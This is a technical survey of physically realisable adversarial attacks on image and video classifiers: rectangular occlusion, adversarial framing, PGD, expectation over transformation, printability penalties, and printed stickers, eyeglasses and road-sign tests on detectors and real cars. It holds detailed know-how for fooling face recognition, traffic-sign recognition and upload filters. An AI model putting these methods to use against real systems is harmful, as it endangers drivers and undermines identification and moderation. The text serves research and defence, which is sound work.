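# Rectangular occlusion attacks and adversarial framing on image and video classifiers

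## What these attacks change, and what "physically realisable" means

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In image recognition, the best-known examples alter every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, so the attacker must be able to edit the file before it reaches the model. Many attackers lack that access but can put a crafted pattern where a camera will record it. Others can edit the file but want to keep the picture inside it intact. Two attacks are simple models of these situations. A rectangular occlusion attack (ROA) covers part of an image with a small rectangle of pixels chosen to raise the model's error. Adversarial framing (AF) adds a thin crafted border around an image or video and usually leaves the content unchanged. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong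 and Vorobeychik, 2019) introduced ROA, and *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018) introduced AF. Both teams worked only with digital images and did not print the patterns.

### Classifiers, clips and loss

An image classifier is a function f that takes an array of pixel values x and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower a loss L(f(x), y), which measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. An attacker changes the input to raise the loss and leaves the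 weights alone.

A video classifier takes a clip, a short run of frames, as one input. The networks that Hara, Kataoka and Satoh (2017) trained for *Can Spatiotemporal 3D CNNs Retrace the History of 2D CNNs and ImageNet?* take 16 consecutive frames of 112 by 112 pixels, or 602,112 colour values. Their filters extend over time as well as height and width, so the score depends on how the picture changes as well as on what each frame contains. To label a longer video, Hara and colleagues split it into clips that do not overlap, average each class's scores across the clips and choose the class with the highest average. A pattern that appears in only one clip may therefore not change the final label. Żołna and colleagues attacked one of these networks. Newer models take larger inputs. In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) attacked V-JEPA2-L with clips of 32 frames at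 256 by 256 pixels, or more than six million colour values.

### The mask formula

Wu and colleagues write the attacks they study in one common form. The attacker looks for the change d that solves

maximise over d: L(f(x + M·d), y)

where M is the mask, an array of the same size as x that holds a 1 at every pixel the attacker may change and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel, so whatever d contains outside the mask disappears. All the physical restrictions sit in M. For an attack that prints a pattern on a pair of spectacles, the ones cover 6.5% of a face image. For ROA on the same faces they form a rectangle of, for example, 100 by 50 pixels, about a tenth of the image, and the attacker also chooses where that rectangle goes.

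The formula can also be written as (1 − M)·x + M·p, where p is the pattern itself. The two forms agree if d equals p − x inside the mask. The second suits a printed object such as a sticker better, because the object hides what lies beneath it and p stays the same while the scene behind it changes. Xia and colleagues apply this form to each video frame separately, warping p to the position of the object that carries it and reducing M wherever a hand or arm passes in front.

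AF needs a small adjustment to fit the mask formula because its standard version adds the border outside the picture. A border four pixels wide, for example, turns a 224-by-224 image into one of 232 by 232. The adjustment is to surround x with a blank margin and then set M to 1 on the margin. Żołna and colleagues also tested a variant they call "Occlude", in which the border covers the outermost pixels of the original image. This variant fits the formula without adjustment but loses a little of the image's content.

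Most research on adversarial examples uses a different constraint. It lets the attacker change every pixel but caps the size of the change:

maximise over d: L(f(x + d), y), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Under the l-infinity version, no single value may change by more than ε. Under the l2 version, the square root of the sum of all squared changes may not exceed ε, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. Rectangle and border attacks instead confine the change to a small region and leave its size there more or less free. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, Wu and colleagues allow an ε of up to 255 inside the rectangle, which lets a value there change to any other. The most similar older constraint is the l0 bound, which caps the number of changed pixels. ROA also requires those pixels to be next to each other, as they would be on a sticker.

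There is a good case for preferring the localised version if security is the concern. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change, but found no compelling example. They also pointed out that the norms used to limit such changes are a poor measure of how visible a change is to people. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it counts as a large change under any of these norms.

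### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can solve these maximisation problems exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It repeats one update:

new x = Proj(x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x))

The gradient gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The attacker keeps only its sign, moves each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects, which means pulling any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest permitted one. (The name speaks of descent because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

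This example uses four grey pixels with invented values and gradients. The mask lets only the middle two change, and the step size is 16. For comparison, the last row shows the same step with no mask and an l-infinity limit of 8.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 120 | 200 | 250 | 30 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
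| After a masked step | 120 | 184 | 255 | 30 |
| After a step limited to 8 | 128 | 192 | 255 | 22 |

With the mask, pixel 2 drops by 16 because its gradient is negative. Pixel 3 would rise to 266, so the projection returns it to the maximum of 255. Pixel 4 has the steepest gradient but does not change because it is outside the mask. Multiplying each change by its gradient gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.31, against 0.71 for the step that may change all four pixels. But the unmasked attack has now used up its allowance, whereas the masked attack can keep lowering pixel 2 until it reaches 0, which is how a localised attack makes up for changing fewer pixels.

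Repeating the gradient step makes an attack considerably stronger in practice. In a digital test on face images, Wu and colleagues ran PGD over all pixels with an l-infinity limit of 4. Seven steps cut an undefended model's accuracy from 98.94% to 13.62%, and twenty steps cut it to 1.70%.

PGD may not find the worst possible input. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images in two standard small-image datasets, the final losses clustered tightly, and they conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. However, their evidence concerns l-infinity limits. With a rectangle, the attacker must also choose among discrete positions, which small changes to pixel values cannot do, so ROA searches for the position separately. AF needs no projection because Żołna and colleagues pass the border's values through a sigmoid function,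 whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, and the mask formula above describes this case. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer, so the attacker replaces y with that label and lowers the loss instead of raising it. ROA is untargeted because Wu and colleagues want a defence that works without having to guess the attacker's goal. Żołna and colleagues tested both targeted and untargeted versions of AF.

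Attacks also differ in how many inputs one pattern must work on. ROA computes a new rectangle for every image. To make a universal pattern, the attacker maximises the average loss over a large collection of examples in advance, then uses the same pattern on all inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2016) showed that such patterns exist for faint changes spread over the whole picture, and AF applies the idea to a border. A printed sticker needs at least some of this generality, because the attacker can't know in advance the exact pixels that the camera will record around it.

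A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) divides black-box attacks into score-based ones, where the attacker receives the model's confidence in each label, and decision-based ones, where the attacker receives only the final label. ROA and AF are both white-box attacks. Żołna and colleagues argue that assuming white-box access is realistic because an attacker without it can train a substitute model and use the resulting pattern against the real one. They rely on earlier work for this and did not test it for borders. NIST gives a more cautious reason for studying white-box attacks, which is that they test a system against the worst case.

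### "Physically realisable"

Wu and colleagues call an attack physically realisable if someone could carry it out on the object itself, it looks unsuspicious, and it causes a state-of-the-art network to misclassify. They count an attack as unsuspicious if the change covers a small part of the object and looks like something one would find there anyway. Stickers on a stop sign pass as vandalism, unlike a printed poster that covers the whole sign.

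The word "could" is important here. Because their purpose is defence, Wu and colleagues simulate the stickers on digital images and set aside whether a pattern would keep working from many viewpoints or whether a printer could reproduce it. NIST uses the same phrase for attacks that are feasible in the physical world, and its examples, such as printed spectacles and stickers on road signs, are ones that researchers did carry out. The phrase "physically realisable" in a paper therefore does not establish that anyone printed anything. A claim that an attack was tested physically needs separate evidence that someone printed, displayed or projected the pattern and recorded it with a camera.

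The argument for testing only in simulation is that it favours the attacker. Someone who can set exact pixel values in a known image has more power than someone who has to print a sticker and attach it to a real object, so Wu and colleagues treat the robustness they measure as a lower bound on robustness to real stickers. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the simulated attacker could reproduce anything a real sticker does to an image, and blur, glare and an awkward camera angle also change pixels outside the mask. The bound also doesn't work in reverse, since a simulated rectangle that defeats a model is weak evidence that a printed one would.

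Gilmer and colleagues raised an older objection to the whole scenario, observing that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Requiring the attack to look unsuspicious partly answers this objection, because a missing sign is more conspicuous than a defaced one. It does not answer their further point that a self-driving car must handle missing signs safely anyway.

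AF was designed for a different problem. Żołna and colleagues imagine someone who wants to get forbidden videos past a sharing site's filters without spoiling them for viewers. The pattern reaches the model without passing through a camera, so viewpoint and printing don't matter. The motive is credible. Gilmer and colleagues describe similar attempts to evade detection with pirated broadcasts of boxing matches, where viewers tolerate odd cropping or an enlarged background as long as they can follow the fight, and they note that pirates already use such tricks. A digital experiment is therefore close to the real attack, apart from any rescaling or compression by the site. However, the experiments attacked models that recognise everyday objects and human actions, not upload filters.

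### Three levels of evidence

Patterns that must pass through a camera can be tested in three ways, listed here from weakest to strongest evidence. In a digital simulation, the researcher pastes the pattern into a stored image or video, perhaps after rotating or dimming it. In digital projection along recorded camera motion, the researcher films a real scene, works out where a flat object appears in each frame, and inserts the pattern there by computer, using a homography (a 3-by-3 matrix that maps a flat pattern to its place and perspective in an image). Print-and-film is the full physical test. The original tests of ROA and AF were digital simulations.

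Simulation can be a poor guide to how well an attack works in the physical world. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a still-image counterpart of digital projection, built from 14,651 photographed road signs, that fits each inserted patch to the sign's angle and lighting. Existing attacks failed on most of the images, and their success in simpler simulations correlated poorly with their success in *REAP*. Printing also weakens patches. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but the printed versions lowered it only to 0.90.

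In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) compared physical and digital patches directly. They attached printed patches to objects in seven scenes, photographed each scene from about 300 positions, and measured the share of photographs in which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. They then warped the same patch to match each camera position and pasted it into a computer rendering of the clean scene. Xia and colleagues made a similar comparison for video, but projected the patch digitally instead of pasting it. They first filmed a plain white patch to find the homographies for the projection. Their success rate counts only clips that the model had labelled correctly before the attack.

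| Test | Digital estimate | Printed and recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Zhang, all views | 51.72% | 45.26% |
| Yuan and Zhang, under 1 m, angle of 45° or more | 59.85% | 0.19% |
| Yuan and Zhang, 1 to 3 m, angle of 45° or more | 55.60% | 66.89% |
| Xia and colleagues, predicting the next action | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| Xia and colleagues, recognising the action | 25.8% | 28.2% |

Yuan and Zhang's overall success rates for digital and real patches are fairly close, but only because large errors cancel out. Near the object and at a steep angle, the digitally pasted patch worked more than half the time and the real one almost never. A little farther away, the real patch did better than the digital one, so the digital success rate for a fixed pattern is not even a reliable upper limit on its physical success rate. In both of Xia and colleagues' tests, projecting the patch along recorded motion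 came within 2.4 percentage points of the printed result. This is encouraging for the method, although the evidence covers only one model and roughly flat surfaces.

Print-and-film also has weaknesses. It is slow, so samples tend to be small. Hingun and colleagues add that research teams use different printers, distances, angles and lighting, which makes success rates hard to compare across papers. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) similarly criticises earlier work on patches because most of the measurement was digital and the real-world part was usually a limited, qualitative demonstration.

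## Making a printed pattern survive the camera

A pattern that fools a classifier as a digital file may fail once printed, because the classifier then receives a photograph of the print. The printer, the light, the viewing angle, the camera and the software that shrinks the picture all change the pattern's colours or shape. Attackers simulate these changes while computing the pattern, or penalise patterns that would not survive them. Most of the techniques date from 2016 and 2017, and researchers still build on them.

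### From file to model

A printer's range of colours, or gamut, covers only part of what a screen can show, and even those colours come out slightly wrong. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured the error from printing a pattern and scanning it back in, which averaged 22.9 levels per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. They had fooled a face-recognition model digitally with changes averaging only 1.7 levels. Changes that faint would be lost in the printing error, so printed attacks usually put strong colours on a small area instead.

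The attacker then attaches the print to an object, whose size and shape limit the pattern. A flat print changes shape when photographed at an angle, and a 3-by-3 matrix called a homography describes the change. Multiplying the point (x, y, 1) on the print by this matrix gives three numbers (a, b, c), and the point appears in the image at (a/c, b/c). Dividing by c makes the far side of the print look smaller than the near side. Four known corners are enough to work out the matrix. Hingun and colleagues checked this model against 44 pairs of photographs of road signs, each sign with and without a printed patch. It placed the patch's corners with about a third less error than only moving and resizing the patch.

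To account for lighting, Hingun and colleagues replace each pattern value P with αP + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. They estimate both numbers from the sign itself. Suppose the dark parts of a sign appear in a photograph at 0.2 and the bright parts at 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, so a pattern printed in pure black and white appears in the photograph as two shades of grey, with 40% of its original contrast.

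Distance removes detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied patterns on vehicle roofs seen from a drone almost directly overhead. They calculate the loss as

ρ = R · g / s

where R is the number of pattern pixels along one side, g is the width on the ground that one camera pixel covers, and s is the length of the printed side. For a pattern 256 pixels across, printed two metres wide and photographed at 5.6 centimetres per camera pixel, ρ is about 7.2. Each camera pixel then averages a block of roughly 51 pattern pixels, and the whole pattern is only about 36 camera pixels wide. Shrestha and colleagues therefore blur the pattern by a matching amount during the optimisation, so that the attack cannot depend on detail the camera will lose.

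The sensor adds random noise, and the camera's software usually compresses the result. Common image and video formats save space by discarding fine detail, especially in colour. Finally, shrinking the picture to the model's input size, for example 224 by 224 pixels, averages neighbouring pixels again.

### Averaging over many views

The most general countermeasure is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. A standard targeted attack raises the probability of the chosen wrong label y\* for one exact image. EOT raises it on average over a distribution T of random transformations, such as rotations, changes of brightness and added noise:

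maximise over x′: E over t from T of [ log P(y\* | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ]

Here x is the original image or surface texture, x′ is the altered version, and t is one randomly drawn transformation. The second term keeps the alteration hard to see by penalising the difference between the two versions in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. The weight λ sets how much that difference counts. An attacker who does not mind a conspicuous pattern can drop this term.

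The attacker cannot compute the average exactly, so at each step they sample a new batch of transformations, apply each one to the current pattern, average the gradients and use the result to update the pattern. The transformations must be differentiable, as rotation, resizing and relighting are. Athalye and colleagues showed that rendering a textured 3D object is too, because each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant.

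The logarithm makes the attack favour patterns that work moderately well in every view. For example, one pattern might give the target label probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 in three views, while another gives it 0.7 in all three. Their average probabilities are similar, at 0.66 and 0.70, but their average logarithms are −1.54 and −0.36, so EOT scores the second pattern much higher.

Athalye and colleagues also used EOT to handle printing errors. For their 3D-printed objects, the transformations multiplied overall brightness by 0.5 to 2 and each colour channel separately by 0.7 to 1.3. The transformations also included shifts in brightness and colour, camera noise and rotation to any angle. This approach suits printers whose colours vary from one print to the next. However, a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change, which makes the pattern more visible. Athalye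 and colleagues expected that a more exact model of the printer's colours would have allowed a fainter pattern.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, adapted EOT to a sticker that should work in any scene:

maximise over p: E over x, t, l of [ log P(y\* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A applies transformation t to patch p and pastes the result at location l in image x. The average now covers scenes and locations as well as transformations. Averaging over scenes alone would not be enough, because Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that universal perturbations do not automatically survive transformation.

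EOT offers no guarantee outside the transformations the attacker has chosen, and adding more of them does not always help. In *DynamicPAE*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call EOT the key current method for physical attacks, but they found that its random transformations make the gradients noisy, because a small change in the simulated scene can change the gradient considerably. Hingun and colleagues added random colour changes and noise while optimising patches for their realistic simulation. One detector missed 15.4% of the patched signs without these additions and 15.4–16.1% with them.

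### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Sharif and colleagues took a different approach to printing, which was to penalise colours the printer cannot produce. Their non-printability score (NPS) for a pixel of colour c is

NPS(c) = product over all p in P of |c − p|

where P is a list of printable colours and |c − p| is the distance between two colours. If c is on the list, one of the factors is zero and so is the whole product. The score for a pattern is the sum over its pixels. To obtain the list, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the RGB colour space and photographed it. This gave more than 10,000 distinct colours, which they reduced to 30 representative ones to save computation.

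A second penalty, total variation (TV), discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera is unlikely to record accurately:

TV(r) = sum over i, j of √( (r(i,j) − r(i+1,j))² + (r(i,j) − r(i,j+1))² )

The full attack combines both penalties with the ordinary classification loss, summed over a set X of photographs of the attacker:

minimise over r: sum over x in X of L(f(x + r), y\*) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

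Sharif and colleagues set κ₁ to 0.15 and κ₂ to 0.25. The attack was too slow for them to explore many other values.

The following example applies the two penalties to invented two-by-two patterns of grey pixels. It assumes that the printer can produce only the greys 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, not pure black (0) or pure white (1).

| Pattern (top row / bottom row) | NPS | TV | 0.15 · TV + 0.25 · NPS |
|---|---|---|---|
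| Black and white checks: 0, 1 / 1, 0 | 0.180 | 3.41 | 0.557 |
| Printable checks: 0.1, 0.9 / 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 2.73 | 0.410 |
| Printable stripes: 0.9, 0.9 / 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.120 |
| Plain grey, not printable: 0.7, 0.7 / 0.7, 0.7 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.024 |

A white pixel scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, a black one scores the same, and the four together score 0.18. In the total variation of the first pattern, the top-left pixel contributes √2 because it differs by 1 from both the pixel below it and the pixel to its right. The top-right and bottom-left pixels each have only one such neighbour, so each contributes 1. The bottom-right pixel has no neighbour below it or to its right and contributes nothing, so the total is 3.41.

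The attack will produce the black and white checks instead of the printable ones only if they lower the classification loss by at least 0.147 more. The last row shows that the penalties discourage unprintable patterns but do not prevent them, since a smooth pattern in an unprintable colour receives a very small penalty. The score also depends on the length of the colour list. Most distances on this scale are below 1, so adding colours usually lowers every score, and scores calculated with different lists are not comparable.

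Printers also reproduce colours within their range inaccurately, so Sharif and colleagues measured which colour comes out for each one requested. If a requested level of 220 prints as 200, an attacker who wants 200 requests 220. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on robot-control models, uses a similar measurement earlier, during optimisation. A small neural network is trained on a colour board and a photograph of its printed copy to predict how colours change. The attack applies that change to the pattern before the homography, so the simulated pattern has roughly the colours that the camera will record.

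The smoothness term has become common, and the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) cites seven later attacks that adopted it. Non-printability scores are also widespread, but Shrestha and colleagues object that researchers typically calculate them from a generic list of colours instead of from the printer they use. Shrestha's team also criticises Sharif and colleagues for this, which seems unfair because Sharif's team printed and photographed their palette.

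Shrestha and colleagues also tested whether an accurate list of printable colours affects an attack's success. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then optimised one patch with the measured colours and another with a uniform range of colours, keeping all 17 other recorded settings the same. They measured each patch's success against a control patch of the same size. In simulated drone images, using the measured colours increased success by up to 12 percentage points on three of six models that assign each pixel a label from a fixed list. It reduced success on another pixel-labelling model and on two of four object detectors. Restricting an attack to printable colours therefore doesn't always weaken it, at least in simulation.

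### Optimising over photographs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, worried that invented transformations would miss some physical effects. They photographed road signs from different distances and angles and in different light, and added synthetic crops and changes of brightness. Their attack, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), then looks for one pattern that works across the whole collection:

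minimise over d: λ · ‖M·d‖ + NPS + E over xᵢ of [ L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d)), y\*) ]

M is the mask from the formula in the previous section, now shaped to look like graffiti or a few stickers. Tᵢ moves and rotates the pattern to match the sign's position and rotation in photograph xᵢ. The first term limits the size of the change. The NPS here counts each distinct colour once.

Eykholt and colleagues choose the mask in two stages. They first let the attack change the entire sign, with a penalty on the sum of absolute changes (the l1 norm), which tends to concentrate the pattern in the few areas where the classifier is most vulnerable. They then place the sticker shapes there and optimise again with an l2 penalty. In their best-known examples the stickers are only black and white, which makes them easy to print.

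Real photographs capture changes in background, glare and camera behaviour that a list of transformations might leave out. However, the sticker is still added digitally to each photograph, so the method does not account for how the printed sticker will reflect light or blur. Athalye and colleagues also objected that collecting enough photographs can be expensive or impossible for many objects, and that the method has no obvious extension to 3D shapes, where the relation between the surface pattern and the image is more complicated.

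### The first printed attacks

All the results in this table are from physical tests. The last column gives the images that each success rate counts.

| Printed object | Goal | Success | Images counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses (Sharif and colleagues) | Any wrong identity | 80–100% | 30–50 photographs of each wearer for each model |
| Eyeglasses (Sharif and colleagues) | One chosen identity | 16–100% | 30–50 photographs of each wearer for each model |
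| Stop sign poster (Eykholt and colleagues) | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 15 positions |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign (Eykholt and colleagues) | Speed limit 45 | 67% | 15 positions |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign, first classifier (Eykholt and colleagues) | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 15 positions |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign, second classifier (Eykholt and colleagues) | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 15 positions |
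| 3D-printed turtle (Athalye and colleagues) | Rifle | 82% | 100 photographs |
| 3D-printed baseball (Athalye and colleagues) | Espresso | 59% | 100 photographs |

For the eyeglass attack, three of the authors wore printed patterns stuck to ordinary glasses. Each print cost about 22 cents. The optimisation moved the pattern by up to three pixels and rotated it by up to four degrees at every step, to allow for the glasses slipping on the nose. The test conditions were easy, with a fixed distance from the camera, a neutral expression and a room without exterior windows.

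Success depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. One author passed for the actor John Malkovich in every photograph, while another passed for the politician Colin Powell in about one in six. When Sharif and colleagues required the winning identity to exceed a confidence threshold, two of the six impersonations failed completely, and the success rate of another fell from 88% to 48%.

Eykholt and colleagues photographed the sign from 5 to 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an image only if the classifier recognised the clean sign from the same position. At 10 feet, the second classifier gave the wrong speed limit when the camera faced the sign directly or at 30 degrees, but read the stop sign correctly at 15 degrees. Fifteen positions are too few to show whether that gap is typical. They also cropped each picture by hand to match the images used for the attack.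 With partly random crops, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell from 100% to 70% on the first classifier and from 80% to 60% on the second.

The method also worked on objects other than signs. One sticker made a standard object classifier label a microwave as a phone in nine of ten positions, and another made it label a coffee mug as a cash machine in ten of fourteen.

Athalye and colleagues photographed the turtle and baseball from all around, so their experiments covered a wider range of views. Their digital results were better than their physical ones, although they came from different examples. Randomly transformed versions received the target label 96.4% of the time for altered flat images and 83.4% of the time for rendered 3D objects.

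Brown and colleagues gave much less physical evidence. They printed their patch on a standard colour printer and placed it on a table beside a banana. The classifier's output changed from banana, with 97% confidence, to toaster, with 99%. This shows that a printed patch can work, but they did not report a success rate over many photographs. Their detailed results come from patches pasted digitally at random places in 400 images at a time. They also tried the print on a phone app whose model they had not used for the attack, and it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggest that the lack of a printability term may be one reason.

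### Drive-by footage and video models

Eykholt and colleagues also tested their altered stop signs on video filmed from a moving car, though the classifiers they attacked were image classifiers, not video classifiers. They started recording with a mounted smartphone about 250 feet from the sign and drove past it at up to 20 miles per hour. They then cropped the sign out of every tenth frame and classified each crop separately. The poster produced the chosen wrong label in all of the crops. The abstract stickers did so in 84.8% of crops for the first classifier and 87.5% for the second.

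These percentages are for single images, each classified without information from the preceding video frame. The optimisation did not account for motion. An attack on a video model has to change the classification of a whole clip, in which the pattern grows, shifts and blurs as the car moves.

The drive-by test covers a realistic range of distances and blur, which a single-image attack must survive. The effect of the 84.8% result on a car is harder to judge. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that the car would take a simple majority vote over its video frames, in which case the attack would easily succeed. Later tests on real cars suggest that many systems combine their observations differently.

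### Physical attacks on still images today

Printed patterns can still fool models that look at one image at a time, but the best evidence since 2022 suggests they are less reliable than early experiments indicated. *REAP*, a road-sign benchmark by Hingun and colleagues, was a turning point because it measured on a large scale how much simple digital tests exaggerate the effect of patches. It tested object detectors, which find and label objects within a larger picture. Hingun and colleagues optimised and tested patches digitally in two ways, on a clean drawing of a sign pasted onto random backgrounds and on photographed signs with realistic perspective and lighting. An attack succeeded if a detector that had recognised the unpatched sign missed or mislabelled the patched one.

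| Patch on the sign | Detector | Simple simulation | Realistic simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 10 by 10 inches | Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| One, 10 by 10 inches | YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| One, 10 by 10 inches | DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Two, 10 by 20 inches each | Faster R-CNN | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| Two, 10 by 20 inches each | YOLOF | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| Two, 10 by 20 inches each | DINO | 96.4% | 83.5% |

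Lighting caused more of the difference than perspective. Without the lighting correction, success rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. The larger patches worked well even in *REAP*'s realistic simulation. Hingun and colleagues point out that Eykholt and colleagues used stickers of about this size, which helps explain their high success rates. Patches that cover so much of a sign are also easy to notice.

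The best test on commercial products is by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They reproduced RP2 and two later attacks, printed the patterns and drove four recent car models past the altered signs. They wanted to stop the cars from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. Since manufacturers keep their sign-recognition models secret, Wang and colleagues optimised the patterns on two public detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars.

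The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, with three drives for each. Only two combinations succeeded, each in all three drives, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when transferring their patterns to other research models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One used RP2, so a method from 2017 could still reliably defeat a commercial system, but an attacker would have had little way of knowing in advance which combination would work.

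Wang and colleagues identified the cars' memory for signs as one possible reason for the failures. Three of the four cars stored a sign after detecting it for as little as one second, and kept it for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there were ten independent moments and the attack had a 90% chance at each, it would hide the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time. A pattern that works in 84.8% of video frames could therefore fail altogether. Making a car detect a sign that isn't there is easier, because the attack only has to succeed once.

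However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had stop-sign memory. In many cases the patterns probably failed because they did not transfer to the cars' models. The tests were also run at only 5 miles per hour in bright afternoon sun, so they do not cover bad light or normal traffic speeds.

Print-and-photograph tests from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, placed printed patches beneath traffic lights and made detectors mistake red for green. They demonstrated attacks in a laboratory with a mobile traffic light and in a test area with permanent ones. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patterns at the edges of traffic signs. Of these printed attacks, this is the most similar to AF, although the patterns lie on the object and not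 around the picture. The attack succeeded less often in photographs of the printed signs than in the digital tests, but it still worked on several classifiers. The signs were printed on A4 paper and were much smaller than real ones, so the results are limited evidence about attacks on real roads.

Yuan and Zhang's printed patches, described in the previous section, are strong evidence that targeted attacks on image classifiers remain possible, although the patches failed in more than half of the photographs. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from their printed vehicle decals, but their test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate their simulation had predicted. The results are consistent with a true rate of up to 13.3%. They cite two earlier studies of aerial images that also found physical attacks much weaker than digital ones, and one that reported a successful transfer.

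### What ROA and AF leave out

The original versions of ROA and AF do not average over camera views, penalise unprintable colours or sharp differences between pixels, or optimise over photographs of one object under varied conditions. AF averages over many images, as Brown and colleagues do, but not over transformations of the border. Wu and colleagues deliberately set aside viewpoint and printability.

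A printable version of ROA would combine the formulas above:

maximise over p and s: E over x, t of [ L(f(A(p, x, s, t)), y) ] − κ₁ · TV(p) − κ₂ · NPS(p)

Here s is the rectangle's position on the object, and x now stands for many photographs of that object. The penalties have minus signs because ROA raises the loss. The method for choosing the position would need to change most. ROA chooses it on the pixel grid of one image, but a sticker stays in the same place on a sign while the sign moves through the picture. The attacker would have to compare positions on the sign by their average effect over many views, using a homography to place the rectangle in each one. From most angles, it would no longer look like a rectangle. Computation would grow roughly in proportion to the number of views, so averaging over 20 views at each step would take about 20 times as many gradient calculations.

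For AF, the useful transformations to add depend on how the attacker delivers the border. For an uploaded video, they are resizing, cropping and compression. Compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker would need to replace it with a smooth approximation.

An attack using a printed border around a screen or poster would be much harder. AF places the border in the outermost pixels of the model's input, but a camera would usually record part of the wall as well or cut off one side of the border. The optimisation would have to include random shifts and crops, as well as perspective, lighting and the two penalties. A thin border is also vulnerable to blur. If the camera recorded the scene at half the intended size, a four-pixel border would shrink to two pixels, and its colours would start to mix with those of the picture and the wall. A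 printed border would therefore probably need to be wider, with larger areas of uniform colour.

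## The rectangular occlusion attack: choosing the place, then the pixels

Printed spectacles and stickers on a stop sign look nothing alike, so a model trained to resist one may still fail against the other, or against an object that nobody has tried yet. To help defenders with this problem, Wu and colleagues looked for what such attacks have in common. In each, the attacker covers part of the thing the model has to recognise. The need to avoid suspicion limits the size of the covered area but not its shape or position. They therefore designed ROA, which replaces the specific objects with one rectangle of fixed size and free position. They tested it only in digital simulation.

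### One rectangle in place of many objects

In the notation of the mask formula, ROA looks for

maximise over s and p: L(f((1 − Mₛ)·x + Mₛ·p), y)

Here s is the position of the rectangle's top-left corner, Mₛ is the mask for that position, and p is again the pattern. The spectacle and sticker attacks fix the mask in advance and optimise only p, while ROA also chooses s.

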